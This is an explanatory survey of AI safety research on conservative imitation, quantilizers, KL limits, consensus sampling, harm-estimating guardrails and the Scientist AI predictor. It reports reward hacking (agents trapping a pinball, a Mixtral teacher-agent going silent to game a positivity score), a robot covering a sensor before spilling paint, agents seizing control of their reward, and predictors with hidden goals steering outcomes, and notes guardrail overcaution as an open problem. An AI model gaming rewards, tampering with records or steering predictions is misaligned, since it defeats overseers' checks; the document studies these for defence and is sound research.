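### Taking the lowest plausible probability

Cohen, Hutter and Nanda designed an imitator that learns during a single run. Like Cohen and Hutter's pessimistic agent, it has a set of mentor models and updates their posterior probabilities whenever the mentor acts. At each step it does the following:

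1. It ranks the models from the most to the least probable. A model belongs to the plausible set if its probability is at least α times the combined probability of itself and all the models ranked above it.
2. For each action, it finds the lowest probability that any model in the plausible set gives that action. It takes the action with that probability.
3. With the probability left over, it asks the mentor to choose.

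Suppose four models have probabilities of 60%, 30%, 8% and 2%. With α at 5%, the third model is included because its probability is above the required 4.9%, but the fourth is excluded because its probability is below the required 5%. With α at 1%, all four are included, so a smaller α makes the agent more cautious.

Now suppose the plausible set contains two models of how the mentor chooses between left and right.

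| | Left | Right | Ask the mentor |
|---|---|---|---|
| First model | 0.7 | 0.3 | |
| Second model | 0.5 | 0.5 | |
| Imitator | 0.5 | 0.3 | 0.2 |

If the first model is correct, the mentor answers "left" to 70% of the requests. Left then happens 64% of the time overall (0.5 + 0.2 × 0.7), compared with 70% if the mentor made every choice.

As long as the true model is in the plausible set, the agent is never more likely to choose an action by itself than the mentor is to choose it. Asking the mentor adds to the action's probability, so if θ is the chance of asking, the total chance of any action is at most (1 + θ) times the mentor's. With θ at 0.2 for ten steps, no sequence of events becomes more than 1.2^10, or about 6.2, times as likely as under the mentor. Anything the mentor would never cause stays impossible. This includes harm that builds up gradually, such as the wear from the floor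 polisher, where Cohen and Hutter's pessimistic agent and its mentor could each cause part of the harm.

### Bounds on requests and on unlikely events

If the true mentor model has prior probability w, it stays in the plausible set forever with probability at least 1 − α/w. This follows from the same martingale argument used for the pessimistic agent.

For requests, Cohen, Hutter and Nanda bound the sum of the cubes of the chances of asking. With A possible actions, the expected value of this sum over the agent's whole life is at most

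s = A · α^(−3) · (24/w + 12).

The agent may keep asking forever, but less and less often. If its probability of asking at step t were 1/√t, the cubes of these probabilities over all steps would add up to only about 2.6, but the agent would still ask about 2,000 times in the first million steps.

The bound on unlikely events uses the same s. Suppose an event would have probability p in the first t steps if the mentor made every choice. The probability that it happens under the imitator while the true model stays in the plausible set is at most

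t²s / [ln R − 3 ln ln(1 + R^(1/3))]³, where R = t²s/(27p).

This bound shrinks to zero as p does, but extremely slowly. With two actions, a w of 10% and an α of 0.1%, the true model stays in the set with 99% probability, but s is about 5 × 10^11. Over 1,000 steps, the bound falls below 1 only if p is less than about 10^(−345,000). So in practice the theorem is informative mainly about events that the mentor would never cause. Cohen, Hutter and Nanda do not know whether a better proof could remove the cubic dependence on α.

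The results also require realizability, meaning that the mentor's policy must be one of the models. The bound on unlikely events further requires that the environment and the mentor respond to an action in the same way whether the agent or the mentor chose it. This condition fails if, for example, a client leaves after learning that a machine wrote the emails.

Designers also have to estimate w to choose α, although they don't know the mentor's policy. As with the pessimistic agent, they can raise w by letting the mentor act first. If half of the models confidently predict one action and half another, a single observation nearly doubles w. But w barely changes with each observation if each wrong model differs from the true model at only one step.

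### A simulated travel agency

Cohen, Hutter and Nanda tested the imitator in a small simulation. A mentor at a travel agency recommends restaurants to three clients by saying yes or no to four features: plenty of vegetarian dishes, a Michelin star, unfamiliar local specialities, and a look that suits Instagram. For each client, she says yes to each feature with a fixed probability of 1/3, 2/3 or 1. There are 12 such probabilities, so the imitator starts with 3^12, or 531,441, possible models of the mentor. A client quits when the recommendations are more than 100 times as likely under a wrong set of probabilities as under the set the client wants. A client who always wants a Michelin star therefore quits after one recommendation of a restaurant without a star.

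With α at 10^(−14), the imitator asked the mentor about 487 times in 32,768 steps, averaged over 20 runs, and no client ever quit. The clients need a recommendation at only three-eighths of the steps, so the mentor made about 4% of the decisions. If all the models start with equal probability, the theoretical limit s is about 10^50, so the imitator needed far less help than the theorem allows.

The imitator was still cautious after 1,000 steps of one run. For one combination of features for the second client, the models in the plausible set gave probabilities from 11% to 44%. The imitator therefore used the lowest, 11%, although the best-fitting model gave 22%.

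The simulation shows that the method can work with few requests, but the conditions were very favourable. The agent's models included the mentor's policy, and the clients objected to exactly the kind of deviation that the imitator avoids.

### Quantilizers

An agent that imitates a trusted person perfectly does no better than that person. In 2015 Jessica Taylor, a researcher at MIRI, proposed the quantilizer as a compromise between imitating a person and maximising a score. A quantilizer starts from a base distribution over actions, for example how likely the trusted person is to take each one. It ranks the actions by expected score and picks at random from the top fraction q, keeping their relative probabilities. When q is 1, it imitates the person, and as q approaches 0, it picks the highest-scoring action that the person might ever take.

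Suppose a caretaker has 1,000 equally likely ways of cleaning an office, and one of them floods a £50,000 server. The score counts only the dirt removed, so in the worst case the way that floods the server also scores highest.

| Who chooses | Chance of flooding the server | Expected harm |
|---|---|---|
| The caretaker | 0.1% | £50 |
| Quantilizer, top 10% | 1% | £500 |
| Quantilizer, top 1% | 10% | £5,000 |
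| Maximiser | 100% | £50,000 |

A quantilizer never makes an action more than 1/q times as likely as it is under the base distribution, which here is the caretaker's behaviour. Its expected harm is therefore at most 1/q times the caretaker's, even if the designers don't know which actions are harmful.

*How Useful Is Quantilization for Mitigating Specification-Gaming?* (Carey, 2019) restates Taylor's proof that no other method gives a better guarantee in this setting. If an agent makes some action 50 times as likely as the person does, all the hidden harm may lie in that action, and the expected harm is then 50 times the person's. An agent that must keep this factor to 10 can make each action at most 10 times as likely as the person does. It scores highest by making the best-scoring actions 10 times as likely until their probabilities add up to 1, which makes it a 10% quantilizer.

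The guarantee weakens when the agent makes many decisions. Suppose a person tosses a coin at each of 20 steps to choose between two actions, and one sequence of 20 choices causes a disaster. The person produces that sequence about once in a million attempts. A 50% quantilizer that treats each step separately always takes the better-scoring action, so it may produce the sequence every time. A quantilizer that ranks whole sequences produces it at most about twice in a million attempts, but it has to compare about a million sequences.

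The guarantee also assumes that the score leaves out harms but no large benefits. Suppose a person takes two actions equally often, one with a hidden benefit of £1,000 and the other with a hidden cost of £1,000, so the two cancel out on average. If the costly action scores slightly higher, a 50% quantilizer always takes it. Carey proves that when hidden benefits and costs are both unlimited, only exact imitation has any guarantee.

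Carey's experiments gave mixed results. In three simulated tasks, an agent that maximised a flawed score gamed it. In a pinball game, for instance, the agent trapped the ball between two bumpers to collect points indefinitely. Quantilizers beat the maximisers on true performance in all three tasks. The 1% quantilizer also did substantially better than plain imitation in a task with a hopping robot, but quantilizers did somewhat worse than imitation in the other two. One of those was pinball, the only task where the theoretical guarantee applied. The agents had only a few hundred to a few thousand recorded runs to learn from, and they copied the best of them imperfectly. The theorem does not account for either source of error.

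### Limits on KL divergence

Developers of language models more often rely on the KL penalty described earlier. As *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) points out, this penalty also limits how much the model can learn. The KL divergence of a policy P from a base policy Q is

KL(P‖Q) = Σ P(x) · ln(P(x)/Q(x)),

where the sum runs over everything the policies might do. With natural logarithms, the unit is the nat. If the base policy does something once in 22,000 attempts, doing it every time costs 10 nats. Doing something that the base policy never does costs an infinite amount.

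A KL limit gives weaker protection against rare actions than a quantilizer, because it caps an average over actions rather than the increase in each action's probability. A 10% quantilizer has a KL divergence of at most 2.3 nats from the trusted person's behaviour. If that person takes an action once in a billion attempts, the quantilizer takes it at most once in 100 million, but another policy with the same KL divergence could take it 13% of the time.

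Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024) show in *Catastrophic Goodhart* that a KL penalty can fail badly when the reward model's errors are heavy-tailed, meaning that extreme errors are not very rare. Suppose the base policy produces an answer that the reward model overrates by a million points once in 10^12 attempts. A policy that produces such an answer once in 10,000 attempts gains 100 points on average, yet its KL divergence from the base policy is less than 0.002 nats. With heavy enough tails, a policy can earn unlimited reward with almost no KL divergence while being no more useful than the base policy. If the errors are light-tailed, as in a bell curve, and independent of true quality, the KL penalty is enough to ensure good results.

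Kwa and colleagues examined two reward models, and most of their measurements suggested light tails. They also searched for text that would get an extreme score. Using the best text they found 1% of the time would have increased the KL divergence by over 13 nats and the reward by less than 0.03 points. This failure therefore did not seem likely in those models, but the errors were probably not independent of quality, and later rewards may have heavier tails. Limiting the range of the reward removes this problem.

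Similar actions can lead to very different outcomes, since a driver who turns the wheel sharply only once can end up in a completely different place. *Correlated Proxies* (2024) compares limits on a policy's actions with limits on the states it visits. In all five test environments, policies trained without any limit exploited the flawed reward. Limits on states worked consistently better than limits on actions in the four environments without human feedback. As a measure of distance from the trusted behaviour, χ² divergence usually did as well as KL divergence or better. It averages the increase in probability rather than the logarithm of that increase, so it penalises large increases much more heavily.

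### When the base policy is only an imitation

A quantilizer or a KL limit protects people only if its base policy is safe. For a language model, the base policy is usually an earlier model that has learned to predict what people write. *RL, but Don't Do Anything I Wouldn't Do* (Cohen, Bengio and colleagues, 2024) shows that staying close to such a model does not guarantee behaving like the people it imitates.

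Suppose a trusted person never presses a certain button. The imitation was trained on too little data to rule this out, so it gives pressing the button a probability of 1% at each step. The agent then behaves exactly like the imitation.

| Comparison | KL divergence per step |
|---|---|
| Agent from imitation | 0 |
| Person from imitation | 0.01 nats |
| Agent from person | Infinite |

Within 500 steps, the agent has a 99% chance of pressing the button at least once. Training would not necessarily correct this, because it reduces the person's divergence from the imitation (the second line of the table). That measure barely penalises an imitation for allowing something the person never does, though it heavily penalises one that rules out something the person does.

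#### Why new situations loosen the limit

An agent that seeks reward can do more than copy the imitation's mistakes, because it can look for the ones that pay. Cohen and colleagues analyse an ideal Bayesian imitation that considers every policy a program can compute and favours short programs. When an event E happens for the first time, they prove that there is a policy that earns nearly the highest possible reward from then on and whose KL divergence from the imitation, measured in bits, is at most

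Δ = K(U) + K(E) + K(v) + d.

K is the length of the shortest program that describes something. The first term is for the reward function U, the second is for recognising the event, and the third is for a number that sets how much reward the policy must earn. The small constant d is for the code that searches for such a policy. One bit is about 0.69 nats.

The proof uses copies of hypotheses, as the precedent theorem for the pessimistic agent does. Every model of the person has a copy that behaves identically until E happens and then follows the reward-seeking policy. Describing the switch takes Δ extra bits, so the copy's prior probability is about 2^(−Δ) times the original's. Data from before E cannot change this ratio, so after E the imitation gives the reward-seeking policy a probability of at least about 2^(−Δ), even if the person would never follow it.

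Such copies provide protection in Cohen and Hutter's agent, which guards against the worst plausible one, but they are a weakness here because the imitation averages over all of them and the agent can choose the one that gives the highest reward.

The agent incurs this divergence only once, however long it goes on seeking reward. Even a limit of 0.01 nats per step allows 100 nats over 10,000 steps, enough for a switch that takes 144 bits to describe. Cohen and colleagues therefore advise developers to consider the total KL divergence.

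More training data helps very little. Cohen and colleagues prove that, as the record grows, the complexity of the simplest event that has not yet happened increases more slowly than any computable function that tends to infinity. For example, the first day of a new year is easy to describe and has never happened before. They compare this with self-driving cars, which still encounter unprecedented road conditions despite enormous datasets.

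The theorem proves that a reward-seeking policy can exist with only a small penalty for departing from the imitation, but it does not prove that training would find one. Such a policy is dangerous only if the reward is flawed enough that near-maximal reward means a bad outcome, for instance because the agent can get it by seizing control of its reward. The theorem also does not apply directly to a trained neural network, because it assumes an ideal imitation that no computer can run.

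A limit on total variation distance, the largest difference in probability that two policies give to any event, would be worse than a limit on KL divergence. Even with a perfect model of the person, an agent under a 1% limit could take the highest-scoring action 1% of the time, although the person would never take it. Limiting KL divergence from the person's policy would rule this out.

### An experiment with Mixtral

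Cohen and colleagues looked for the same effect in Mixtral 8x7B, a language model from late 2023 that is far weaker than current ones. They trained an agent to play a teacher in a written conversation, while the original model played the student. Another program scored each of the student's replies from 0 to 1 for how positive it was, and the agent tried to maximise the total. Each conversation ended after 256 tokens (words or parts of words).

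Each agent's KL divergence from the original model was limited to either 10 or 20 nats over the whole conversation. Cohen and colleagues built this limit into the agents because they had trouble tuning the usual penalty. They trained three agents with the 20-nat limit and four with the 10-nat limit, but discarded one of the four because it had not learned to earn much reward.

With a budget of 20 nats, the agents, acting as the teacher, learned to say nothing. An empty reply from the student counts as neutral and scores 0.5, so a silent teacher could collect many half-points in a short space. The agents used most of their budget on the first few empty messages. After that, the original model also predicted silence, so continuing used almost none of the budget. The agents also switched from double to single line spacing to fit in more replies. With 10 nats, the budget was too small to force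 silence every time, but the agents still managed it fairly often.

Cohen and colleagues doubt that even one in 22,000 real teachers would keep answering a student with silence, even after remarks such as "I didn't want to bother you." If they are right, the agent was more than 10 nats from human behaviour, although it was within 10 nats of the model. They did not measure the agent's distance from human behaviour directly.

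With a total budget of 10 nats, empty messages were about as common in longer conversations as in shorter ones. With 20 nats, they were more common in the longer conversations. The average divergence per token was lower in the longer conversations, but the behaviour was no closer to the original model's.

GPT-3.5-turbo, another old model, judged pairs of conversations. The table shows how often it preferred the first of each pair.

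| Pair | First judged better | First judged more complex or unpredictable |
|---|---|---|
| 20-nat agent against original model | 11.3% | 4.0% |
| 10-nat agent against original model | 15.3% | 29.0% |
| 20-nat agent against 10-nat agent | 17.7% | 14.3% |

The experiment supports the claim that an agent can push an imitation into simple behaviour that people would hardly ever show, with only a small measured departure from the imitation. It does not test the claim that reward-seeking policies are simple, because silence is simple for other reasons. The score also rewarded short exchanges, so a better score might have prevented this particular failure. The experiment used only one task and one model, and Cohen and colleagues considered the model too weak to show the failure exactly as the theory describes it.

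Later work has mostly dealt with errors in the reward. In best-of-n sampling, a model writes n answers and a reward model picks the one it scores highest. Like a quantilizer with q at 1/n, this makes any answer at most n times as likely as it was under the original model. *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* (2025) proves that for a broad class of such methods, true quality inevitably rises and then falls as selection gets stronger, as it does in practice. The paper offers an algorithm for finding how strong the selection should be. *From Curiosity to Caution* (2026) instead penalises atypical answers, and proves that this helps in a simplified model. The pessimistic reward model of Xu and colleagues addresses the same problem. All three approaches could complement a better imitation, but none of them improves the imitation itself.

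### Staying close to a pessimistic imitation

Cohen and colleagues propose using the conservative imitator from 2022 as the base policy. If the true mentor model is in its plausible set, the probability it gives an action is never higher than the mentor's. Lowering the probabilities in Q can only raise KL(P‖Q), so for any policy P,

KL(P‖conservative imitator) ≥ KL(P‖mentor).

A policy that stays within 10 nats of the imitator is therefore within 10 nats of the mentor. In the button example, the plausible set includes a model in which the person never presses it, so the imitator gives pressing a probability of 0. Any policy with finite KL divergence from the imitator never presses it either.

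The agent must be able to refuse to act, because the imitator's probabilities may add up to less than 1, as in the example with left and right, where they add up to 0.8. An agent that always chooses for itself then has a KL divergence of at least 0.22 nats at every such step, so it would use up a budget of 10 nats within 45 steps. If the plausible models disagree completely, every action has a probability of 0 and no finite budget is enough. Cohen and colleagues suggest that the agent ask a person whenever it does not choose an action. They also accept that staying near human behaviour limits how far a very capable system could surpass people.

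Nobody has tested this repair on a language model, because Cohen and colleagues do not know how to approximate the imitator efficiently. A group of separately trained models could stand in for the plausible set, but Cohen and colleagues hesitate to recommend this where a catastrophe is possible, unless there is a strong argument that the group covers all relevant possibilities. Young's results on disagreement between neural networks also give reason for doubt, since the networks may agree even when none of them has learned the answer.

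#### Consensus sampling

A related method already runs on real models. Kalai, Kalai and Zamir (2025), in *Consensus Sampling for Safer Generative AI*, combine k models on the assumption that at least s of them are safe, without knowing which. In each round, the algorithm picks a model at random and draws an answer from it. It accepts the answer with a probability equal to

(average of the s lowest probabilities that the models give the answer) / (average of all k probabilities).

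If the algorithm accepts no answer in R rounds, it abstains. Kalai and colleagues prove that its chance of giving an unsafe answer is at most R times the average chance for the safest s models.

When s and R are both 1, the algorithm follows the same rule as the conservative imitator, except that it abstains where the imitator would ask. Models that give probabilities of (0.7, 0.3) and (0.5, 0.5) again produce (0.5, 0.3) and a 20% chance of no answer. A second round raises the two probabilities to 0.6 and 0.36 and cuts the chance of no answer to 4%, so more rounds give more answers but less protection.

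Kalai and colleagues tested the method on three sources of images, one of which hid a credit card number in every picture. Picking a source at random would return such a picture a third of the time. With s set to 2, consensus sampling returned none in 30 attempts. It abstained in 37% of attempts when allowed one round, and never when allowed four. The attack that hid the numbers was deliberately simple, and 30 attempts are too few to rule out an error rate of several per cent.

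Long answers are the main obstacle, because even harmless language models seldom agree on exact wording. The conservative imitator would have the same difficulty choosing one word at a time. If the plausible models left 10% of the probability unassigned at each word, the imitator would have about a 0.003% chance of writing 100 words without asking for help. Models agree more easily on short, tightly specified answers, such as a yes-or-no decision or a chemical formula.

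*Towards Provably Secure Generative AI* (2025) modifies consensus sampling so that it always gives an answer. If every round fails, the algorithm returns one of the rejected answers that came closest to acceptance. This makes a chatbot more useful, but an agent near a trap would lose its fallback just when the models disagree most.

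## Blocking actions whose possible harm is too high

A guardrail is a separate check that estimates the chance that an agent's proposed action will cause harm and blocks the action if the estimate is above a set limit. The agent may propose any action, whereas a conservative imitator does only what a trusted person might do. The hard part is estimating the chance of harm from actions that nobody has tried.

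### Shielding with a known model

The estimate is easy when the designers know how the environment works. Suppose a cleaning robot skids into the stairwell on 0.1% of slow passes and 3% of fast ones. With a limit of 1%, the check allows slow passes and blocks fast ones. Nils Jansen and colleagues described this method, called probabilistic shielding, in 2020 for Markov decision processes with known probabilities. The shield's reliability depends on the accuracy of its model. If someone waxes the floor, the shield will keep using the old skid rates.

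In *Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?*, Bengio, Cohen and colleagues (2024) designed a guardrail for environments that are not fully known. It uses many world-models to estimate separately how much harm an action would cause. The guardrail follows a rule from Yoshua Bengio's blog post from earlier that year, *Towards a Cautious Scientist AI with Convergent Safety Bounds*. Under this rule, an agent should not take an action if any plausible hypothesis predicts that it would cause major harm.

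### Why an average can miss the truth

Suppose ten experts have world-models that fit the data equally well. One of them is right, but nobody knows which. Nine put the chance of harm from an action at 0.1%, and the tenth puts it at 90%. The average is 9.1%, so the action passes a limit of 10%, even though the true chance is 90% if the tenth expert is right. The highest of the ten estimates can't be below the true chance, because the correct expert's estimate is among them.

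The average is still the right estimate of the risk if each expert is equally likely to be correct. But it depends heavily on the weight given to each expert. If the committee had given the tenth expert a weight of only 1%, the average would have been about 1%. The highest estimate doesn't depend on the weights, as long as the correct expert stays on the committee. In practice some world-models are far less plausible than others, so the guardrail needs a rule for which ones to include.

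### Two bounds on harm

Let P(τ) be the posterior probability of a world-model τ, and h(τ) the chance of harm it gives for the proposed action. The simpler guardrail finds the world-model τ̃ with the highest product P(τ) · h(τ) and blocks the action if h(τ̃) is above the limit. Bengio and colleagues prove that after some finite number of observations,

h(τ*) ≤ h(τ̃),

where τ* is the true world-model. The theorem assumes that the observations are independent draws from one fixed distribution. It also assumes realizability, and that no two world-models on the list make identical predictions.

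With enough independent data, the true world-model becomes the most probable one and stays so. From then on,

P(τ*) · h(τ̃) ≥ P(τ̃) · h(τ̃) ≥ P(τ*) · h(τ*).

The first step holds because τ* is the most probable, and the second because τ̃ has the highest product. Dividing by P(τ*) gives the bound.

The theorem doesn't give the number of observations this takes, and with fewer the guardrail can be badly wrong. Suppose the true world-model has a posterior of 10% and gives a 90% probability of harm, while a rival has a posterior of 60% and gives a 20% probability. Multiplying the posterior by the probability of harm gives 0.09 for the true model and 0.12 for the rival, so the guardrail picks the rival and reports a 20% probability of harm.

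An agent's observations are rarely independent. For data of any kind, Bengio and colleagues use the plausible set of the conservative imitator, where a smaller α lets in less probable hypotheses. The guardrail blocks an action if any world-model in the set puts the harm above the limit. Let w be the prior probability of the true world-model. If α is less than δ · w, then with probability at least 1 − δ,

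h(τ*) ≤ the highest h(τ) in the plausible set

at every step and for every action the agent might consider. This follows from the same martingale argument as for the imitator, which keeps the true world-model in the set. The bound therefore holds from the first step, and the true world-model never has to become the most probable. Realizability is still necessary.

If w is 1% and δ is 5%, α has to be below 0.05%. Any world-model with a posterior of at least 0.05% can then block an action by itself.

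Finding every member of the plausible set is hard, so Bengio and colleagues also give a weaker bound that doesn't require it. This bound is the highest value of P(τ) · h(τ), divided by δ · w. But with the same values of δ and w, even a world-model with a posterior of 1% and a 10% probability of harm gives a bound of 200%, which is useless because a probability can't exceed 100%.

### The exploding bandit

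Bengio and colleagues tested these guardrails on a slot-machine problem with 10 arms and up to 25 steps. Each arm has a random selection from ten possible features. A list determines which features add to the reward, and an arm's average reward is the number of those features it has. Individual rewards vary around that average with a standard deviation of 1. The agent can see the features but not the list, so it starts with 1,024 (2^10) equally likely world-models. It picks arms partly at random, favouring those with the highest expected reward.

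If a single reward exceeds a threshold E, the bandit explodes and the episode ends. The best-paying arms are therefore the most dangerous, which imitates a conflict between profit and safety. The researchers set E to the expected average reward of the best arm, about 4.1. An arm that pays 4.1 on average explodes half the time, and one that pays 2.1 explodes about 2% of the time.

The researchers compared four guardrails. Each blocks an arm when the arm's estimated chance of an explosion is above a limit C. The episode also ends if the guardrail blocks every arm.

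| Guardrail | Estimate of harm |
|---|---|
| Independent-data | From the world-model with the highest product of posterior and harm |
| General-data | The highest in the plausible set, which depends on α |
| Averaging | The average over the posterior |
| Cheating | The true chance |

The cheating guardrail knows the true model, so it works like a shield. Over 10,000 episodes, it had almost no explosions when C was small enough, but many when C was 0.1, because C limits the risk of each step separately. An agent that took a 10% risk at all 25 steps would have a 93% chance of an explosion. The averaging guardrail had no explosions when C was small but many when C was larger, and it generally earned less than the cheating guardrail.

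The results of the general-data guardrail depended strongly on α. With α close to 1, it used little more than the most probable world-model, so it blocked few arms and the bandit often exploded. Raising α also increased the reward up to a point, but with C at 0.1, a high α caused so many early explosions that the reward began to fall. With α close to 0, the guardrail blocked almost everything, even when C was larger, so the bandit rarely exploded but earned little reward.

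A small α is so restrictive because of how the problem is designed. A 95% guarantee requires α to be below 0.05/1,024, or about 0.00005. All 1,024 world-models are then in the plausible set at the start, including the one in which every feature adds to the reward. In that world-model, an arm with two features has a 1.7% chance of exploding. With C at 1%, the guardrail therefore allows only arms with one feature or none. About 90% of episodes have no such arm and would end before the first step.

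For intermediate values of α, the general-data guardrail performed much like the averaging one, sometimes better and sometimes worse. The independent-data guardrail was about as cautious as the general-data one with a low α, although its assumptions did not hold. The experiment therefore doesn't show that using the worst plausible estimate is better than using the average. But the conditions were ideal for the averaging guardrail, because the agent's prior matched the way the researchers drew the hidden lists. Worst-case estimates should help most when the prior is wrong, and the experiment did not test that case.

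In another test, the agent chose arms at random, with no blocking and no explosions. For larger values of α, the worst plausible estimate was at least as high as the true risk far more often than the theorem guarantees, but mostly for the safer arms. For arms with a 50% chance of exploding, a large α usually gave an estimate below the true risk.

### Harm and the record of harm

A guardrail learns about harm from records that an agent may be able to interfere with. Suppose a sensor records every time a robot spills paint. One world-model defines harm as paint on the floor, and another defines it as a spill recorded by the sensor. As long as the sensor works, no data can show which definition is right.

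If the robot covers the sensor and then spills paint, the record shows no harm. Only the second world-model predicted this, so the evidence now favours it even though it is wrong.

With a small enough α, both world-models very probably stay in the plausible set until the recording first fails. If the first world-model also counts covering the sensor as harm, the guardrail can block the first attempt to cover it. Like the pessimistic agent's precedent theorem, this protects only against a first occurrence. After a successful attempt, the correct world-model may drop out of the set.

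### What a working guardrail would need

Bengio and colleagues list overcaution as an open problem. Some simple world-models fit any amount of data and still rate a harmless action as dangerous, and nobody has established a limit on how much these models would hamper the agent. They suggest that a mentor could demonstrate harmless behaviour.

The guardrail is also hard to compute, because before each action it has to estimate posteriors over a huge number of world-models and then search for a cautious one. Bengio and colleagues suggest training neural networks to do both. They would also like bounds for partial explanations, similar to the stories people tell themselves about what might go wrong, since a complete model of the world is too large to search.

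In the blog post, Bengio points out that including a false hypothesis in this approximation only makes the guardrail too cautious, whereas omitting a hypothesis can make it approve a disastrous action with high confidence. Sampling hypotheses from the network will not reveal the omission, because the network rarely generates hypotheses to which it assigns low probability. Bengio suggests a more exploratory search, and ensuring that the network covers every theory in the scientific literature, so that it would miss only hypotheses that people have also missed.

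Someone also has to specify what counts as harm. Bengio and colleagues think labelling enough examples by hand is impractical. They propose that the system learn to interpret descriptions in ordinary language and keep several interpretations when a description is ambiguous. Finally, they warn that the agent proposing the actions might learn to find loopholes in the estimator.

### A predictor with no stake in the outcome

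An estimator with goals of its own might deliberately understate harm. *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (Bengio, Richardson and colleagues, 2026) proposes a design, Scientist AI, that aims to prevent this. Its core is the Predictor, a neural network that estimates the probability that a statement is true. The Predictor takes no actions, and separate code that people can inspect controls how its answers are used. *AI Safety* (Lu and Bengio, 2026) gives the example of an agent planning to install a software patch. The Predictor estimates the chances that the patch will fix the flaw, interrupt an essential service or create a new weakness, and the code compares these estimates with fixed limits.

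The design addresses two possible sources of hidden goals. One is imitation, since a model that learns to continue human writing may pick up the writers' motives. The developers therefore label most of the training data as things that people said. For example, "Company X stated that its product is safe" is a record of a statement, and the Predictor has to work out from all the evidence whether the product is safe. Only direct measurements, computation results and proven statements count as facts. The 2026 paper sets requirements for this labelling but gives no algorithm for it.

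The other source is reward for the effects of an answer. Suppose a system publishes the probability that a bank will fail, and a forecast of 90% starts a run that ruins the bank. If developers kept whichever system best matched later events, they might select one that causes bank runs. Under the consequence-invariance condition, training may not reward, penalise, rank or select a Predictor because of the actual, predicted or desired effects of releasing its answers. The Predictor learns from a fixed dataset, which may include past bank runs, and it can predict the effects of its own forecast. The results of its forecasts may enter the dataset only for a later training run, as ordinary observations.

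#### What the condition rules out

The formal version of the condition uses shuffles of the future, which exchange possible futures without changing the past or any prior probability. It requires training to treat a Predictor and its shuffled counterpart alike.

Bengio and colleagues illustrate this with a token on a number line. The token moves one place left or right at each step, and its chance of moving right equals the published prediction, limited to between 25% and 75%. Any prediction in that range is therefore accurate. A Predictor with a hidden goal of getting the token to +5 could steer it there by predicting 75% whenever it was below +5 and 25% whenever it was above.

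The shuffle here swaps left and right. A Predictor that the swap leaves unchanged must give mirror-image answers at opposite positions. If it gives 75% at +3, it must give 25% at −3. It therefore can't steer towards +5 from both sides, but it can still steer towards 0, because 0 is its own mirror image. A trained Predictor may lack even this limited protection, because the condition applies to the training process and the Predictor may still make lopsided errors. Bengio and colleagues also say that the condition is hard to test from a system's behaviour.

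Self-fulfilling predictions also require a choice between answers that would each come true. Heitzig (2026), in *Unbiased Canonical Set-Valued Oracles Via Lattice Theory*, imagines a start-up whose investors will read the forecast of its success. A forecast of either 10% or 90% would come true. In the Scientist AI design, the surrounding code chooses between such answers by explicit rules that people can audit, such as preferring the one with less predicted harm. Heitzig thinks a capable system might learn to exploit any such choice, and instead proposes that the system report a set of probabilities rather than one number. This has to be the smallest set that contains exactly the probabilities that could come true if readers acted on any part of it. Such a set always exists, so the system has nothing to choose.

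#### The guardrail's rule

The 2026 guardrail compares the chance of harm if the system releases an answer with the chance if it withholds it:

increase in risk = logit P(harm | release) − logit P(harm | withhold),

where logit p = ln(p/(1 − p)). If the increase reaches a set threshold, the system withholds the answer. This scale responds strongly to relative changes in small risks. Going from 1% to 2% is an increase of 0.70, while going from 50% to 60% is only 0.41, so a threshold of 0.5 would block the first change and allow the second.

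The Predictor gives one probability, which approximates the average over the posterior, so the 2026 design again has the problem of the correct minority, in a milder form. If withholding an answer carries a 0.1% risk, the committee's average of 9.1% is an increase of 4.6 in log-odds, which would exceed almost any threshold. But if the world-model that predicts a 90% chance of harm has a posterior of only one in 10,000, and the others still predict 0.1%, the average is only 0.109%. That is an increase of 0.09, and the answer would probably pass. The 2024 guardrail with an α of 0.0001 would block it.

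### The bound on dangerous predictors

Training has an element of chance, so it might still produce a dangerous Predictor by accident. Bengio and colleagues call a Predictor dangerous if using it behind its guardrail would raise the risk of a specified harm by more than a set amount, compared with withholding every answer. They group all possible Predictors into narrow bands according to their training loss, which measures how far they are from the ideal posterior. They then prove that at every stage of training,

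probability of a dangerous Predictor ≤ C · R.

R is the largest share of dangerous Predictors in any band before training starts, when the network's settings are random. C is the largest factor by which training can multiply that share in any band. If R were one in a trillion and C were 1,000, the probability would be at most one in a billion.

Within each band, the dangerous share after training is at most C · R by definition. The overall share is an average over the bands, so it is also at most C · R. The theorem is therefore informative only if both numbers are small, which Bengio and colleagues argue for but don't prove. They expect C to be small because nothing in training rewards harm, and R to be small because the harms they have in mind would take many coordinated errors.

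They give the example of a guardrail for a mental-health chatbot. For the chatbot to seriously harm 100 users over 100 critical messages each, the Predictor would have to wrongly approve 10,000 messages. If 1% of the Predictors in a band made any given error, and the errors were independent, the share making all 10,000 would be 10^(−20,000).

The theorem doesn't assume that errors are independent, and the real errors could be strongly related. A Predictor that treated every friendly message as harmless could make all 10,000 errors for the same reason. If 1% of the Predictors in a band did this, R would be at least 1%. Bengio and colleagues acknowledge that their argument for a small R can fail if harmful errors are of a kind common among Predictors with similar loss.

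R is also hard to measure, because a network with random settings almost never has the low loss of a trained one. Researchers could disprove a claimed value by finding many dangerous Predictors in one band, but failing to find any would not prove that R is small.

#### Harms outside the bound

The theorem assesses danger using the ideal posterior rather than actual outcomes, so even a perfect Predictor may approve an action that leads to a hazard if the data contain no sign of that hazard. Bengio and colleagues also exclude uncoordinated honest errors, misuse by people, adversarial questions and interactions between several Predictors. They leave the safety of agents built around the Predictor to future work.

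Small approved risks can also add up. If 50 answers each raised the risk by 0.1 on the logit scale, and the increases were additive, a risk of 0.1% would become about 13%. The designers therefore need a limit on the total as well as on each answer. The rule also assumes that withholding an answer is the safe default, which may be false in an emergency.

### Objections to the design

Bengio and colleagues raise some objections themselves in the 2026 paper, including that the Predictor may have internal knowledge it does not report. They reply that a second component, the Explainer, has to state the assumptions behind a prediction in ordinary language, and the Predictor then estimates whether each one is true. An explanation that doesn't support its conclusion raises the training loss. They accept that this solves only part of the problem, because some internal knowledge may be impossible to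 put into words.

Another critic, responding to a 2025 version of the proposal in a comment on the LessWrong post *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks*, argues that a powerful enough predictor will probably form hypotheses about itself, and that something equivalent to goals could follow. The 2026 design explicitly includes such hypotheses, because the Predictor has to model the effects of its own answers. The design's safety depends on training never rewarding those effects.

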